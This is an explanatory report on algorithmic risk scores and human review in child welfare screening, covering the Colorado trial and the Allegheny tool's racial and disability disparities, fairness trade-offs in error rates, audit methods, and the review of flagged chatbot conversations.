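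The county made its screening decisions in teams. Each weekday morning, three or four teams, each with about five workers and a supervisor, went through the referrals that had come in since the last meeting. They heard the caller's account read aloud, looked the family up in databases and typed notes into a shared document. Then one of them, usually the supervisor, checked the tool. The team talked until everyone agreed on a response.

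The score summarized the household's history, mainly its past contact with child welfare agencies. It didn't use the new allegation, and nearly everything it did use was in records the team could look up. In training, workers practiced on examples that showed why the score couldn't settle a case. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and a long history doesn't justify a visit when the new allegation doesn't meet the legal standard. Nobody faced consequences for ignoring the tool, but teams wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

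The main results come from statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the referral. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Hospital visits | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
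| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

The headline figure, a 21 percent fall in injury admissions, is the difference between about 17 and 13 admissions per 100 children. It narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, as does the fall in visits for substance exposure. But all six measures moved in the same direction, and the index that combines them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). That fall is about a ninth of the gap between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who didn't. Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance but not a way to combine them, and one of the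 alternative combinations they tried gave a p-value of 0.100.

Most strikingly, the share of children in the top 1 percent of the index, the worst-off group, was 1.5 percent without the tool and 0.6 percent with it, or about 20 fewer children. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but this comparison wasn't in the registered plan either. The trial was too small to show much about foster care, since it would probably have missed even a 15 percent change in removals.

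The benefit probably didn't come from a general reminder that the county was testing a tool. For 11 percent of the children in the tool group, workers tried to see the score while it was temporarily unavailable, and these children did no better than the control group.

The trial wasn't fully independent of the people who built the tool. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics developed the tool, supplied the scores and kept the record of which families were in which group. The trial is also part of a research program that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who helped design the AFST. Because of a coding error by the developers, some families were randomized only among families with the same number of siblings, and Grimon and Mills had to adjust for this. But the developers had no access to the hospital records that supplied the main outcomes,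 a Princeton research center paid for the work, and the registered plan limited the choices anyone could make afterward. These protections matter, but a trial run by people with no tie to the tool would be more convincing.

### What the score changed

Workers with the tool did not investigate more families or shift their visits toward children with high scores, so neither explains the benefit. With or without the tool, a child who scored 20 was about as likely to be investigated as a child with a much lower score. An earlier draft of the paper reported a slight shift away from high-scoring children, but that result came from 544 children whose referrals went to an overflow group that never consulted the tool. The 2026 version excludes those children.

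A flat relationship between scores and visits has plausible explanations. The new allegation often matters more than the family's past, and the law dictates the decision in some cases. Investigators had also already visited 30 percent of the children with the highest score within the past year, so another visit might have added little.

Within each range of scores, however, workers with the tool made better choices about which referrals to investigate. Among children whose referrals workers closed, those in the tool group later scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on the hospital index of harm than those in the control group. Since nobody visited either group, the difference suggests that teams with the tool closed safer cases. In the homes they visited, investigators found an injury on about 11 percent of children in the tool group, compared with 6 percent in the control group.

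Grimon and Mills looked for the reason in the teams' notes. They used software to sort the notes from about 11,000 referrals into 131 topics, then tried to predict from the topics whether a team had seen a score. The predictions were only slightly better than chance, but too consistently so to be luck. Given a random pair of referrals, one with a score and one without, they identified which was which about 55 percent of the time. By counting words, Grimon and Mills also found that teams with a score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new," "prior" and "immediate."

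They interpret this to mean that the score took over summarizing a family's history, which freed the team to ask what had changed since. Nearly all of the measured benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear." But the evidence from the notes is thin. The tool's screen listed a score for every child in the household, so note-takers might have mentioned siblings only because they were copying down the scores. The score may also have worked simply by prompting people to think about the family's past, whatever the number was.

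The Colorado results also show why an agency shouldn't judge a tool by how often staff agree with it. Children there seem to have been safer even though decisions moved no closer to the tool's score. In Allegheny County, decisions did move closer to the score after the launch, but the measured gains were modest.

### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

If the score predicts harm and workers don't follow it, perhaps the county should have let the algorithm decide which cases to investigate. The trial couldn't test this directly, because the law requires some investigations that the algorithm would have skipped. Grimon and Mills estimated the result instead. They ranked the children in the control group by score and assumed the algorithm would investigate the top 30 percent, the same share that workers chose. This sorts the children into four groups.

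| Workers' decision | Algorithm's decision | Harm assumed under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | Same as recorded |
| Close | Close | Same as recorded |
| Investigate | Close | Same as recorded, as if losing the visit did no harm |
| Close | Investigate | Recorded harm, minus an assumed benefit from the visit |

The third row favors the algorithm because it lets the algorithm cancel visits with no downside for anyone. Even so, under realistic assumptions about how much a visit helps, children did slightly better on average when workers who could see the score made the decisions. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance. For child safety, then, the evidence supports only the claim that full automation shows no sign of doing better. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that people with the tool "would outperform algorithmic automation."

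A second calculation tested whether the county should have required an investigation for every child who scored 20, the top of the scale. Among children with this score whose referrals workers closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above with it. Seeing the score had apparently led workers to pick out the most endangered children with this score on their own, so requiring them to investigate the rest would have added many visits for little gain.

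Both calculations concern a narrow algorithm. The county limited the algorithm's inputs to family history, partly so that workers would know they had information it lacked. An algorithm that also used the allegation, or that estimated how much each child would benefit from a visit, would do better against the workers. Grimon and Mills also considered a hypothetical ranking of children by the harm they later suffered. If visits help a lot, investigating the top 30 percent of that ranking would do better than the workers did. No real tool could produce this ranking, but the result shows that workers with the score left room for improvement.

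### When people make the decision worse

The Colorado result conflicts with much other research. De-Arteaga and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, found that people who use a decision aid often decide no better than people without one, and tend to remain less accurate than the algorithm alone. Courts that gave judges risk scores expected to jail far fewer people before trial, but the scores had little or no effect, largely because judges varied so much in how they used them. In an online experiment that Cheng and Chouldechova describe, participants who saw a risk assessment made less accurate predictions than the assessment itself, and couldn't tell how accurate their own predictions or the assessment's were.

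Some people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and override it even when it is more reliable than they are. Others trust it too much, which researchers call automation bias. A reviewer with this bias may fail to act because the software raised no alarm, as pilots in highly automated cockpits have done. The reviewer may also act on a false alarm despite evidence against it, which in medicine can lead to needless tests. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' review, time pressure and complex tasks make automation bias worse, and having to answer to others for a decision reduces it.

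Reviewers may also correct only the errors they already worry about. When clerical mistakes produced wrong sentencing recommendations in Maryland, judges tended to discount those that were too harsh but followed those that were too lenient for violent offenses. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, corrected scores that were too low more readily than scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may care more about avoiding false negatives. That may well be the right priority, but it means human review can't be relied on to prevent needless investigations.

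These studies probably differ from the Colorado trial because of what the people knew. Participants in an online experiment see the same facts as the algorithm and have no training in the task, so their disagreements with it are mostly noise. Colorado's workers had the caller's allegation, knew that the algorithm didn't have it, and had to defend their reading of it to four colleagues. Because two or three features differ, the comparison can't show which mattered most. Another randomized trial, of a similar tool in a different agency, found shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. The pandemic disrupted that trial and left it too small to detect effects on children, according to Grimon and Mills, so the Colorado finding still hasn't been properly replicated.

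### Four ways to divide the work

Agencies and companies can give people more or less control over a flag. The arrangements differ mainly in who has to make an effort to correct a mistake.

| Arrangement | Example | Who corrects an error | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Colorado's team meetings | Workers, by weighing the score against what else they know | Sound warnings that workers ignore |
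| Default that needs approval to override | The AFST's rule for high scores | A worker who persuades a supervisor | Needless investigations that nobody contests |
| Automatic action with appeal | ChatGPT's age prediction | The user, by proving the flag wrong | Missed minors, and adults who never appeal |
| Automatic action alone | A crisis line that appears after certain messages | Nobody, until the company adjusts the filter | Every error the filter makes |

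Advice works best where staff are skilled and have time to use it. Elsewhere, a default can stop staff from ignoring a serious warning. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey's comparison of children on either side of Allegheny's threshold, described earlier, suggests that the default itself prevented injuries. The Colorado estimate that a mandatory rule would add little may differ from this result because the two counties screened cases differently. In Colorado, a team discussed each case, and a team that had seen a score of 20 would have had to agree unanimously to close it. In Allegheny, a single screener made the recommendation, so a rule that brought in a supervisor may have supplied some of the scrutiny that Colorado's teams already provided.

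An appeal is useful only if the harm can be undone. An adult who loses access to some content for a day can get it back, but an appeal can't undo a visit that a family has already had. Appeals also leave the work to the user, and they reveal only the errors that someone contests.

Acting automatically, without human review, suits responses that do almost no harm when applied to the wrong person. Its one advantage over human review is that its error rates are just those of the filter, which adding a reviewer can make worse.

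### When a reviewer improves on the filter

How good a reviewer has to be can be calculated. The middle setting of the invented chatbot filter flagged 4,400 accounts, of which 1,150 belonged to teenagers in danger and 3,250 did not. Suppose that a reviewer now reads each case before anyone calls the parents, and can dismiss the flag. Write a for the share of false flags that the reviewer dismisses and b for the share of correct flags dismissed by mistake. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alerts, review does more good than harm when:

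a × 3,250 > 20 × b × 1,150

The review is therefore worthwhile only if a, the share of false flags the reviewer dismisses, is at least 7 times b, the share of correct flags dismissed. A reviewer who dismisses half of the false flags and 5 percent of the correct ones prevents 1,625 needless calls and misses about 58 more teenagers, which count as much as 1,150 needless calls, so the review is worthwhile. If the reviewer dismisses 10 percent of the correct flags instead, the misses count as much as 2,300 needless calls, and the company would do better without the review. A reviewer who dismisses flags at random, so that a equals b, always makes things worse.

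The standard a reviewer must meet rises as the filter improves. At the strict setting, with 900 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, a would have to be 18 times b. A reviewer who helped with a crude filter could therefore do harm with a better one, with no change in skill.

To reach such a ratio, a reviewer first needs information that the model lacks. Every account flagged at the middle setting is above the cutoff for calling the parents, so a reviewer who knew only the score would have no reason to dismiss any of them. Allegheny's screeners could hear the caller and had the correct records, and Colorado's teams had the allegation. The information may also be about the response rather than the risk, such as a teenager's fear of the parent the company would call.

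The reviewer then needs time to find and use that information. An Allegheny screener spends 25 to 35 minutes taking a call and completing the report, and about a quarter of Colorado's team discussions lasted at least 15 minutes. A reviewer with 30 seconds per case will tend to approve whatever the software flagged.

Reviewers need the authority to dismiss flags. If they can't dismiss one, or are penalized for doing so, both a and b will be near zero. The company can still say that a person checked every case, but the check only delays the alert. Screeners in Allegheny had to justify overriding a high score and still did so often, which suggests that a modest barrier doesn't prevent disagreement.

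The case for feedback rests more on reasoning than on these studies. A reviewer who never learns how dismissed cases turned out can't discover that b is too high. Cheng and Chouldechova found that experienced screeners were no better than new ones at compensating for wrong scores, and Grimon and Mills saw no sign that workers improved during the trial. Poor feedback may be one reason, since a closed referral that never comes back could mean either that the child was safe or that nobody reported further harm.

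### The moderator reading a flagged chat

The studies above concern child welfare workers, so applying them to moderators takes some inference. A moderator who reviews a flagged conversation, as OpenAI's reviewers do before the company alerts a parent, mostly reads the same words that the filter scored and lacks the outside information that made Allegheny's screeners useful. The moderator may still understand those words better than the filter does, because a person can recognize song lyrics, a running joke or a scene from a novel, particularly if the company shows the whole conversation and not just the message that triggered the flag.

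Even with more reading time, a moderator who sees only flagged chats couldn't catch the harmful ones that the system missed. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, handled every referral, whatever its score, and their clearest success was catching families whom the tool had rated too low. The moderator can fix only false positives, which the screeners found hardest to correct.

How much time moderators have to review flags depends on the company's budget. Reading 4,400 flagged conversations for ten minutes each would take about 730 hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work for one person. Moderators are likely to get poor feedback, because the company seldom hears what happened to a teenager after a flag was dismissed. They usually have the formal authority to dismiss a flag, but if the company reviews only the dismissals that end badly, moderators will learn to approve every flag.

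A company could test whether its moderators help by mixing into their queue some conversations that a panel of clinicians had already judged, without saying which ones, and counting how many false and correct flags each moderator dismissed. The clinicians' judgments are imperfect, but they would give a rough estimate of a and b. If the ratio fell short, the company could give moderators more context and more time, or take them out of the decision and choose a response mild enough for the filter to trigger by itself.

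## Checking who bears the errors in child welfare screening

A screening system with few errors overall can still make most of them in one group of families. In Allegheny County, 13.5 percent of residents are Black, but about half of all referrals involve a Black child, so Black families bear a large share of the hotline's errors with or without an algorithm. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite estimates that agencies nationwide investigate Black children 88 percent more often than White children and place them in foster care more than twice as often.

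Critics expected the AFST to widen these gaps because it was trained on records that may reflect agencies' bias. Its developers hoped it would narrow them by giving every screener the same summary of a family's history. Research since 2022 has found some evidence for both views.

### The score without the screeners

In the GroupLens study, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues calculated what would have happened between August 2016 and May 2018 if the county had investigated every referral that scored 15 or more, the range the software labeled high risk, and closed the rest. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of White children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When workers made the decisions using the tool, the gap was 9 points.

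County officials objected that the researchers had relied on old data, according to Pulitzer Center's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), an Associated Press investigation. They also called the research "hypothetical" because workers can always override the tool.

The complaint about the data was partly justified. In April 2022, county staff told the researchers that the variable used to identify children contained errors, and recommended a different way of excluding families with open cases. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations on new files from the county, leaving 35,697 records instead of 51,750.

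| Who decides | Original data: Black and White children investigated | Gap | Corrected data: Black and White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% and 41.2% | 11.3 | 50.5% and 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone | 71.0% and 51.0% | 20.0 | 67.9% and 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% and 52.8% | 9.0 | 50.2% and 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main finding held in the corrected data, but a finding about accuracy did not. An investigation counted as right if the agency removed the child within two years or somebody referred the child again within two months, and a closure counted as right if neither happened. In the original data, the tool alone made the right decision for 51.0 percent of children, and workers with the tool did so for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the tool alone was right for 48.4 percent and workers with the tool for 50.4 percent.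 Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

The county's other objection, that nobody proposed letting the AFST decide alone, is true. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, said it never would. This doesn't invalidate the study, because the procedure did include a default for high scores, which applied to 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of White children. The final gap was smaller only because workers' decisions narrowed it.

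The direction of the tool's gap is more certain than its size, which depends on the cutoff. GroupLens tried cutoffs from 10 to 20, and 15 gave the second-largest gap. The researchers chose 15 partly because the tool would then have investigated about as many children as the workers did. That reason no longer holds in the corrected data, where the tool alone would have investigated 58 percent of children and the workers investigated about 47 percent. At the cutoff for the high-score default, the gap shrinks to 11.7 points, still wider than the workers' 7.1.

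Interviews with nine caseworkers and four supervisors suggest why workers' decisions were less unequal. Most thought the tool gave too high a score to families with long histories with public agencies, which Black families more often have. Some workers said they paid no attention to race, while five said they considered whether racial bias had affected who got reported. One of the five was reviewing the case of a 15-year-old who needed nine root canals and hadn't seen a dentist in five years. The dentist's office had tried to get him to come in but never reported the family, and the caseworker believed this was because the boy was White. If so, unequal reporting had also harmed a White child, who went without help.

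### Before and after the launch

Rittenhouse and colleagues tested whether the racial gap in screeners' own decisions changed once they had the tool. They compared neglect referrals involving at least one Black child with those involving White children but no Black children, from 2010 to September 2019. Before the launch, screeners investigated the first group 10.9 percentage points more often. Afterward the gap was 3.3 points smaller, a reduction of 31 percent. Some of the original gap reflected differences in allegations, children's ages and risk scores. Adjusting for these left a gap of 6.4 points, which the tool's introduction cut by 3.1 points.

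Most of the change came from referrals with scores of 18 to 20. In that range the gap fell by 6.0 points, or 65 percent, apparently because the default led screeners to investigate high-risk White families they would not have investigated before. The reduction among high-risk referrals lasted, but the overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and then widened again over the following years, so the average reduction of 3.3 points probably overstates the long-term effect.

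The racial gap in removals also narrowed. To separate the tool's effect from other changes in the county, Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports as a comparison group, since the law requires investigating those whatever the score. Before the launch, a neglect referral involving a Black child was 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months. The tool reduced this gap by an estimated 1.7 points, or 48 percent, but the estimate was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. A simpler comparison without the abuse reports showed a clearer reduction of 1.9 points, though it can't rule out the effect of some other reform.

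Two of the three authors, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, built the AFST under contract and still work with the county. They disclose this, and other researchers can apply to the county for the data. Still, not all earlier estimates match the published one. In 2022 the county gave the Associated Press an unpublished analysis by the developers that found "no statistically significant effect of the algorithm on this disparity." A year later, an early version of the Rittenhouse study put the reduction in the removal gap at 73 percent, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), but the published figure is about half.

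The county's summary also reports a second evaluation by the Stanford researchers, in which the investigation gap shrank by 32 percent. The summary doesn't mark that result as statistically significant, and the period after the launch, October 2019 to March 2021, included the first year of the pandemic. The Colorado trial also found narrower gaps, but Black children made up only 4 percent of those involved with the agency in that county.

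### How both findings can be true

A tool's ratings can be more unequal than screeners' decisions, and using the tool can still make those decisions less unequal. Suppose a tool would rate 40 percent of Black families and 20 percent of White families as high risk. Before they have the tool, screeners investigate 70 percent of these high-risk Black families and 50 percent of the high-risk White families. They also investigate 40 percent of the remaining Black families and 35 percent of the remaining White families. The county then introduces the tool with a default that raises the investigation rate to 75 percent for high-risk families of both races and changes nothing else.

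| Who decides | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Tool alone, investigating only high-risk families | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Workers with the tool | 54% | 43% | 11 points |

GroupLens compared the second row with the third, and Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the first with the third. In this example, the gap narrows because screeners investigate more White families, without sparing any Black family a visit. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether the additional White children were in danger.

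The two teams disagree about one comparison that both made. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, the gap in workers' decisions fell only slightly after the launch, from 7.8 to 7.1 points. They counted children rather than referrals, used a shorter period and made no adjustments, any of which could explain why their result differs from the other team's. The Allegheny evidence therefore shows fairly clearly that the tool did not widen the gap in investigations, but it is weaker evidence that the tool narrowed it.

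### Gaps that danger doesn't explain

A racial gap in investigation rates can reflect a difference in danger rather than unfair screening. Suppose screeners investigate 80 percent of children in danger and 40 percent of safe children, whatever their race. If 20 percent of referred Black children and 10 percent of referred White children are in danger, screeners will investigate 48 percent of Black children and 44 percent of White children. The 4-point gap comes entirely from the difference in danger. If screeners instead investigate 50 percent of safe Black children but still 40 percent of safe White children, the gap grows to 12 points, and the difference in danger doesn't justify the extra 8.

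Economists use the term "unwarranted disparity" for a gap between children with the same potential for future maltreatment. To estimate it, Rittenhouse and colleagues treated a child as in danger if the child would enter foster care within six months if left at home. Nobody can observe that outcome for every child the county investigated, so they calculated a range for the disparity. It was roughly 9–10 percentage points before the launch and about 6–7 afterward, so most of it remained. The reduction was largest among high-risk referrals.

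The estimate may be off because removal is an imperfect proxy for danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study by Baron and colleagues, which found that calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for maltreatment. If Allegheny's courts and caseworkers behave similarly, some of the Black children treated as endangered in the estimate would have stayed at home had they been White, and the true unwarranted disparity would be larger. Other research suggests that poverty puts more Black children at real risk, and that controlling for income shrinks or reverses the gaps in foster care. Both explanations could be true, and a county's removal records aren't enough to determine how much each contributes.

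### The errors before and after

Narrower gaps would be bad if they came from missing more children, so Rittenhouse and colleagues counted both kinds of error among neglect referrals. They treated a closed referral as a false negative if the county removed a child from that family within six months. They defined a false positive in two ways, as an investigation that either led to no removal within six months or confirmed no allegation.

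| Errors per 10,000 referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a child removed within six months | 150 | 117 | 302 | 270 |
| Investigated, but no removal within six months | 3,703 | 3,558 | 4,282 | 4,120 |
| Investigated, but no allegation confirmed | 2,169 | 1,782 | 2,479 | 2,022 |

Missed cases fell by 22 percent for White referrals and 11 percent for Black referrals, and investigations without a removal fell by 4 percent for both. The second definition of a false positive counts far fewer investigations as false positives, because many investigations confirm an allegation without leading to a removal. Under that definition, false positives fell by 18 percent for both groups.

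The racial gap in errors hardly changed after the county introduced the tool. Before the launch, the county missed 152 more cases per 10,000 Black referrals than per 10,000 White referrals, and afterward it missed 153 more. The gap in investigations that didn't lead to a removal fell from 579 to 562 per 10,000 referrals. The tool's introduction coincided with fewer errors for everyone, which matters more than equality to a child who might be missed, but Black families still bore more of both kinds of error.

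These figures are shares of all referrals, so they are not the usual false positive and false negative rates. Calculating sensitivity would require comparing the missed cases with all the children in danger, and the table doesn't include that total. Referrals of Black children could produce twice as many misses because screeners are worse at recognizing danger in Black families, because more of the referred children are in danger, or because the agency removes Black children more readily.

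The table is also a simple before-and-after comparison. The evidence is weakest for missed Black children, where a one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.047. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.09. Over the same period, investigations without a removal became less common among neglect referrals but more common among abuse reports, which provides some reassurance about false positives. Abuse reports can't provide a similar check on misses, because the county investigates every one.

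Not every group of families gained on every measure. Among referrals with the highest scores, investigations without a removal became more common for both races, as expected from a default that sends investigators to more of those homes. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that this may have left some of these families worse off, but suggest that the visits may also have brought help that made a removal unnecessary. Under the other definition of a needless investigation, such investigations fell in this group too. A family that had a frightening visit and got no help afterward would reasonably consider it an error under either definition.

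### Design choices that work as policy

Comparing Black and White families does not show which parts of the tool produce unequal scores. In 2023 the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that analyzes data for human rights work, examined the model's weights and the data behind them. They argued that the developers had treated decisions about which families to investigate as technical choices and made them without a public debate. In a 2017 report, the developers described one threshold for selecting variables as "rather arbitrary."

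A family might have three children with scores of 5, 10 and 18. A teacher calls the hotline because she is worried about the child who scored 5. The software uses the highest score in the household, so the referral falls under the high-risk rule and the default is to investigate. If the software used only the score of the child named as the victim, the screener would see a 5.

Scoring a household by its highest-scoring child makes large families look riskier. If each child had a 15 percent chance of a high score, independently of the others, a family with three children would have a 39 percent chance of getting at least one. Siblings share much of their history, so the real increase is smaller but still substantial. In the auditors' data, Black and non-Black children received most individual scores at similar rates. When each household was given its highest score, 33 percent of Black households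 and 20 percent of non-Black households counted as high risk. Family size doesn't fully explain this gap, because Black households also scored higher than non-Black households of the same size.

The county has reason to look at the whole household. It required staff to assess every child on a referral before it had the tool, and a toddler may be in danger even if the caller was worried about an older brother. But the developers mostly reported the model's accuracy for individual children. When the auditors measured accuracy for households, which is how screeners use the model, they sometimes found worse rankings, more false positives and larger racial differences.

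Cutoffs also mean that households with nearly the same score can be treated differently. A screener decides whether to investigate a household that scores 17, while a household that scores 18 is investigated by default. A variable that adds one point can therefore trigger a default investigation for a family just below the cutoff.

Some of these variables never expire. The model records whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, no matter how long ago. The jail marker applies even if the person wasn't convicted. In the auditors' data, 65 percent of Black households and 40 percent of non-Black households had the jail marker. For juvenile probation, the figures were 27 and 9 percent. A parent who spent a night in jail at 19 can't remove the marker, even after finishing drug treatment or finding a safer home.

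When the auditors retrained the model without these permanent markers, the standard measure of ranking quality fell only from 73.9 to 73.7 percent. Removing all the juvenile probation data had the same small effect on ranking quality, but over 10 percent fewer families with a probation record were then labeled high risk. The two models rank children about equally well but flag different families, so a county has to choose between them on grounds other than ranking quality.

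Dropping the permanent markers wouldn't have made scores equal for Black and non-Black households. For referrals listing five or more people, the high-risk rule covered 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of non-Black ones. Without the markers, the gap fell from 17.4 points to 15.6. Race was not a variable in the model, although HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* lists it as one. Leaving race out of a model doesn't remove racial differences in jail records, poverty and past investigations.

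### Disabled and poor parents

The model version the auditors studied included three variables from the county's behavioral health records, which cover treatment for mental illness and addiction. The auditors found that children whose alleged abuser had a behavioral health record scored up to three points higher than children who were identical in every other respect the model considered. A household that would otherwise score 16 could cross the high-risk cutoff because a parent had once sought treatment for depression.

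Parents who pay for a private therapist leave no such record in the county's databases. One caseworker told GroupLens that, for this reason, a family on welfare would score higher than a comparable family with private insurance. The tool could therefore produce more false positives among poor families and more false negatives among wealthier ones. The county has answered that the effect of poverty isn't so simple. In a document GroupLens cites, it said that for 45 percent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families without benefits. Later versions of the tool dropped information about welfare and food stamps. Dalton told the Associated Press that the county was considering adding private insurance data, which could make the errors more equal by placing more families under surveillance.

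The auditors asked the county for comment twice before publishing and received none. When a reporter later asked about their criticisms, a county spokesman said the county doesn't comment on legal matters, according to Youth Today. Putnam-Hornstein defended the variables in the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, saying she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, computerized or manual, that ignored parents' mental health and substance use. Robyn Powell, a law professor who studies the rights of disabled parents, argued in the same article that the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids governments from using criteria that single out disabled people.

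Both may be right about their facts. Untreated addiction can endanger a child, and a screener would want to know about it. But a record of treatment is a crude sign of untreated illness, and the auditors found that a model without any behavioral health data ranked children almost as well. That makes it harder to argue that the county needs these variables.

The dispute reached the federal government through the case of Andrew and Lauren Hackney. In 2021 they took their seven-month-old daughter to an emergency room because she wasn't eating enough, and the county took her into custody. Andrew had had a stroke, and Lauren has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Their lawyer, Robin Frank, says a caseworker told them that "the machine" had labeled them high risk. If so, the score reached a caseworker, and the county says caseworkers aren't supposed to see it. Nothing public shows what the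 score was or whether it affected the decision.

Frank filed a complaint with the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division for the Hackneys and filed or helped with two others. In January 2023, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* reported that the department was examining the tool for possible discrimination against disabled parents. Frank says the department opened a formal investigation the next month. The department declined to comment and does not appear to have announced an outcome.

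Parents can't easily challenge a score they never see. Dalton opposes giving them the score because she worries that sharing it would discourage people from seeking services. Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool, says it will share scores with families who ask.

### Why the error rates can't all be equal

An agency might try to settle these disputes by requiring equal error rates for every group. It would first have to choose which error rates to equalize, because when base rates differ between groups, equalizing some makes others unequal.

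Suppose a tool screens 1,000 families in each of two groups. A child is in danger in 10 percent of the families in group A and 5 percent of those in group B. The agency requires the tool to have the same sensitivity (60 percent) and precision (30 percent) in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families with a child in danger | 100 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged, at 60% sensitivity | 60 | 30 |
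| All flags, at 30% precision | 200 | 100 |
| False positives | 140 | 70 |
| Harmless families | 900 | 950 |
| Share of harmless families flagged | 15.6% | 7.4% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the tool finds the same share of endangered children. But a harmless family in group A is twice as likely to be flagged. The general relationship follows from the definitions. If b is the base rate, then:

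false positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision) / precision × b / (1 − b)

When sensitivity and precision are fixed, a higher base rate b means a higher false positive rate, unless the tool makes no false positives or finds no real cases.

Suppose the agency instead requires a false positive rate of 10 percent in both groups and keeps the sensitivity at 60 percent. Group A now has 60 correct flags and 90 false ones, a precision of 40 percent. Group B has 30 correct flags and 95 false ones, a precision of 24 percent. Harmless families in both groups are now equally likely to be flagged, but an investigator who visits a flagged family in group B is much less likely to find a child in danger. The agency would usually need a different cutoff for each group to get these rates, and using different cutoffs could be illegal if the groups are races.

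A better tool makes the conflict less severe but cannot remove it. If precision in the first example rose from 30 to 60 percent, the false positive rates would fall to 4.4 and 2.1 percent, and the gap between them would shrink from 8.2 percentage points to 2.3.

An agency can also misuse the result by treating every gap in error rates as unavoidable. The formula takes the base rates as given, but in child welfare they usually come from removals or confirmed allegations. If the agency removes children from group A for conditions it would tolerate in group B, part of the difference in base rates comes from the agency's own bias. Even with accurate base rates, the formula only accounts for a gap of a particular size. The first version of the AFST, for example, had different precision for Black and White children with the same top score, so a county using it couldn't have defended unequal false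 positive rates as a consequence of equal precision.

### What an auditor should check

An audit should measure errors for the unit that the decision affects. In Allegheny County that is the household, because one child's score can send an investigator to see all the children. The auditor should count misses and false positives separately for each group. Dividing false positives by the number of safe families gives the chance that a safe family gets a needless visit, and dividing misses by the number of endangered children gives the chance that an endangered child goes without help. Errors per 1,000 residents would also include the effect of unequal reporting, which a comparison of referred families leaves out.

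Auditors should count errors under at least two definitions of harm, such as removals from the home and injuries treated in hospital. If Black families have a much higher base rate of removal than White families but a similar rate of serious injury, auditors should suspect that removal is the less reliable measure of harm. Checking rankings across groups also helps, because a model may rank children well within each racial group yet rate safe Black children as higher risk than endangered White children. The ACLU's auditors ran this test and found that the AFST did significantly worse for Black people.

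To learn what the tool adds, an auditor has to compare three sets of decisions: those staff made before they had it, those the tool would make alone, and those staff make with it. The comparison should use several cutoffs, including one at which the tool would select as many families for investigation as the staff do. Otherwise, a gap may appear only because the tool selects more families.

The auditor should then retrain the model without each disputed group of variables to see which families cross the cutoff and how much accuracy changes. Changing one record at a time, such as a parent's history of treatment, shows how many points that record contributes to the score. Disability needs special attention because the county's databases record publicly funded treatment rather than disability itself. An auditor could ask a sample of investigated parents whether they have a disability, and look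 for children the screening missed among hospital patients with private insurance.

Small counties may not have enough cases to reach a conclusion. Missed cases among Black referrals in Allegheny fell from 302 to 270 per 10,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of that size at the usual significance level, an auditor would need about 43,000 Black referrals before the launch and as many after it. The county had about 40,000 in total over almost ten years. An auditor with too few cases should report the range of gaps that the data can't rule out, because readers could otherwise mistake "no significant difference" for evidence of fairness.

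Finally, the agency should have a chance to correct the data before the audit is published, and outsiders should be able to rerun the analysis afterward. Stapleton and colleagues released their code along with the corrected results. After the county changed the files, their finding about racial gaps held up, but their finding about accuracy reversed.

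## Deciding which users to treat as minors

Outsiders could count the Allegheny tool's errors themselves because the county shared its records. The public evidence on ChatGPT's age check is mainly one figure from a newspaper and complaints from adults. More is known about other age checks. A US government laboratory tests software that estimates age from faces, New York has limited how many minors a check may miss, and Australia has surveyed children whose accounts the platforms were supposed to close.

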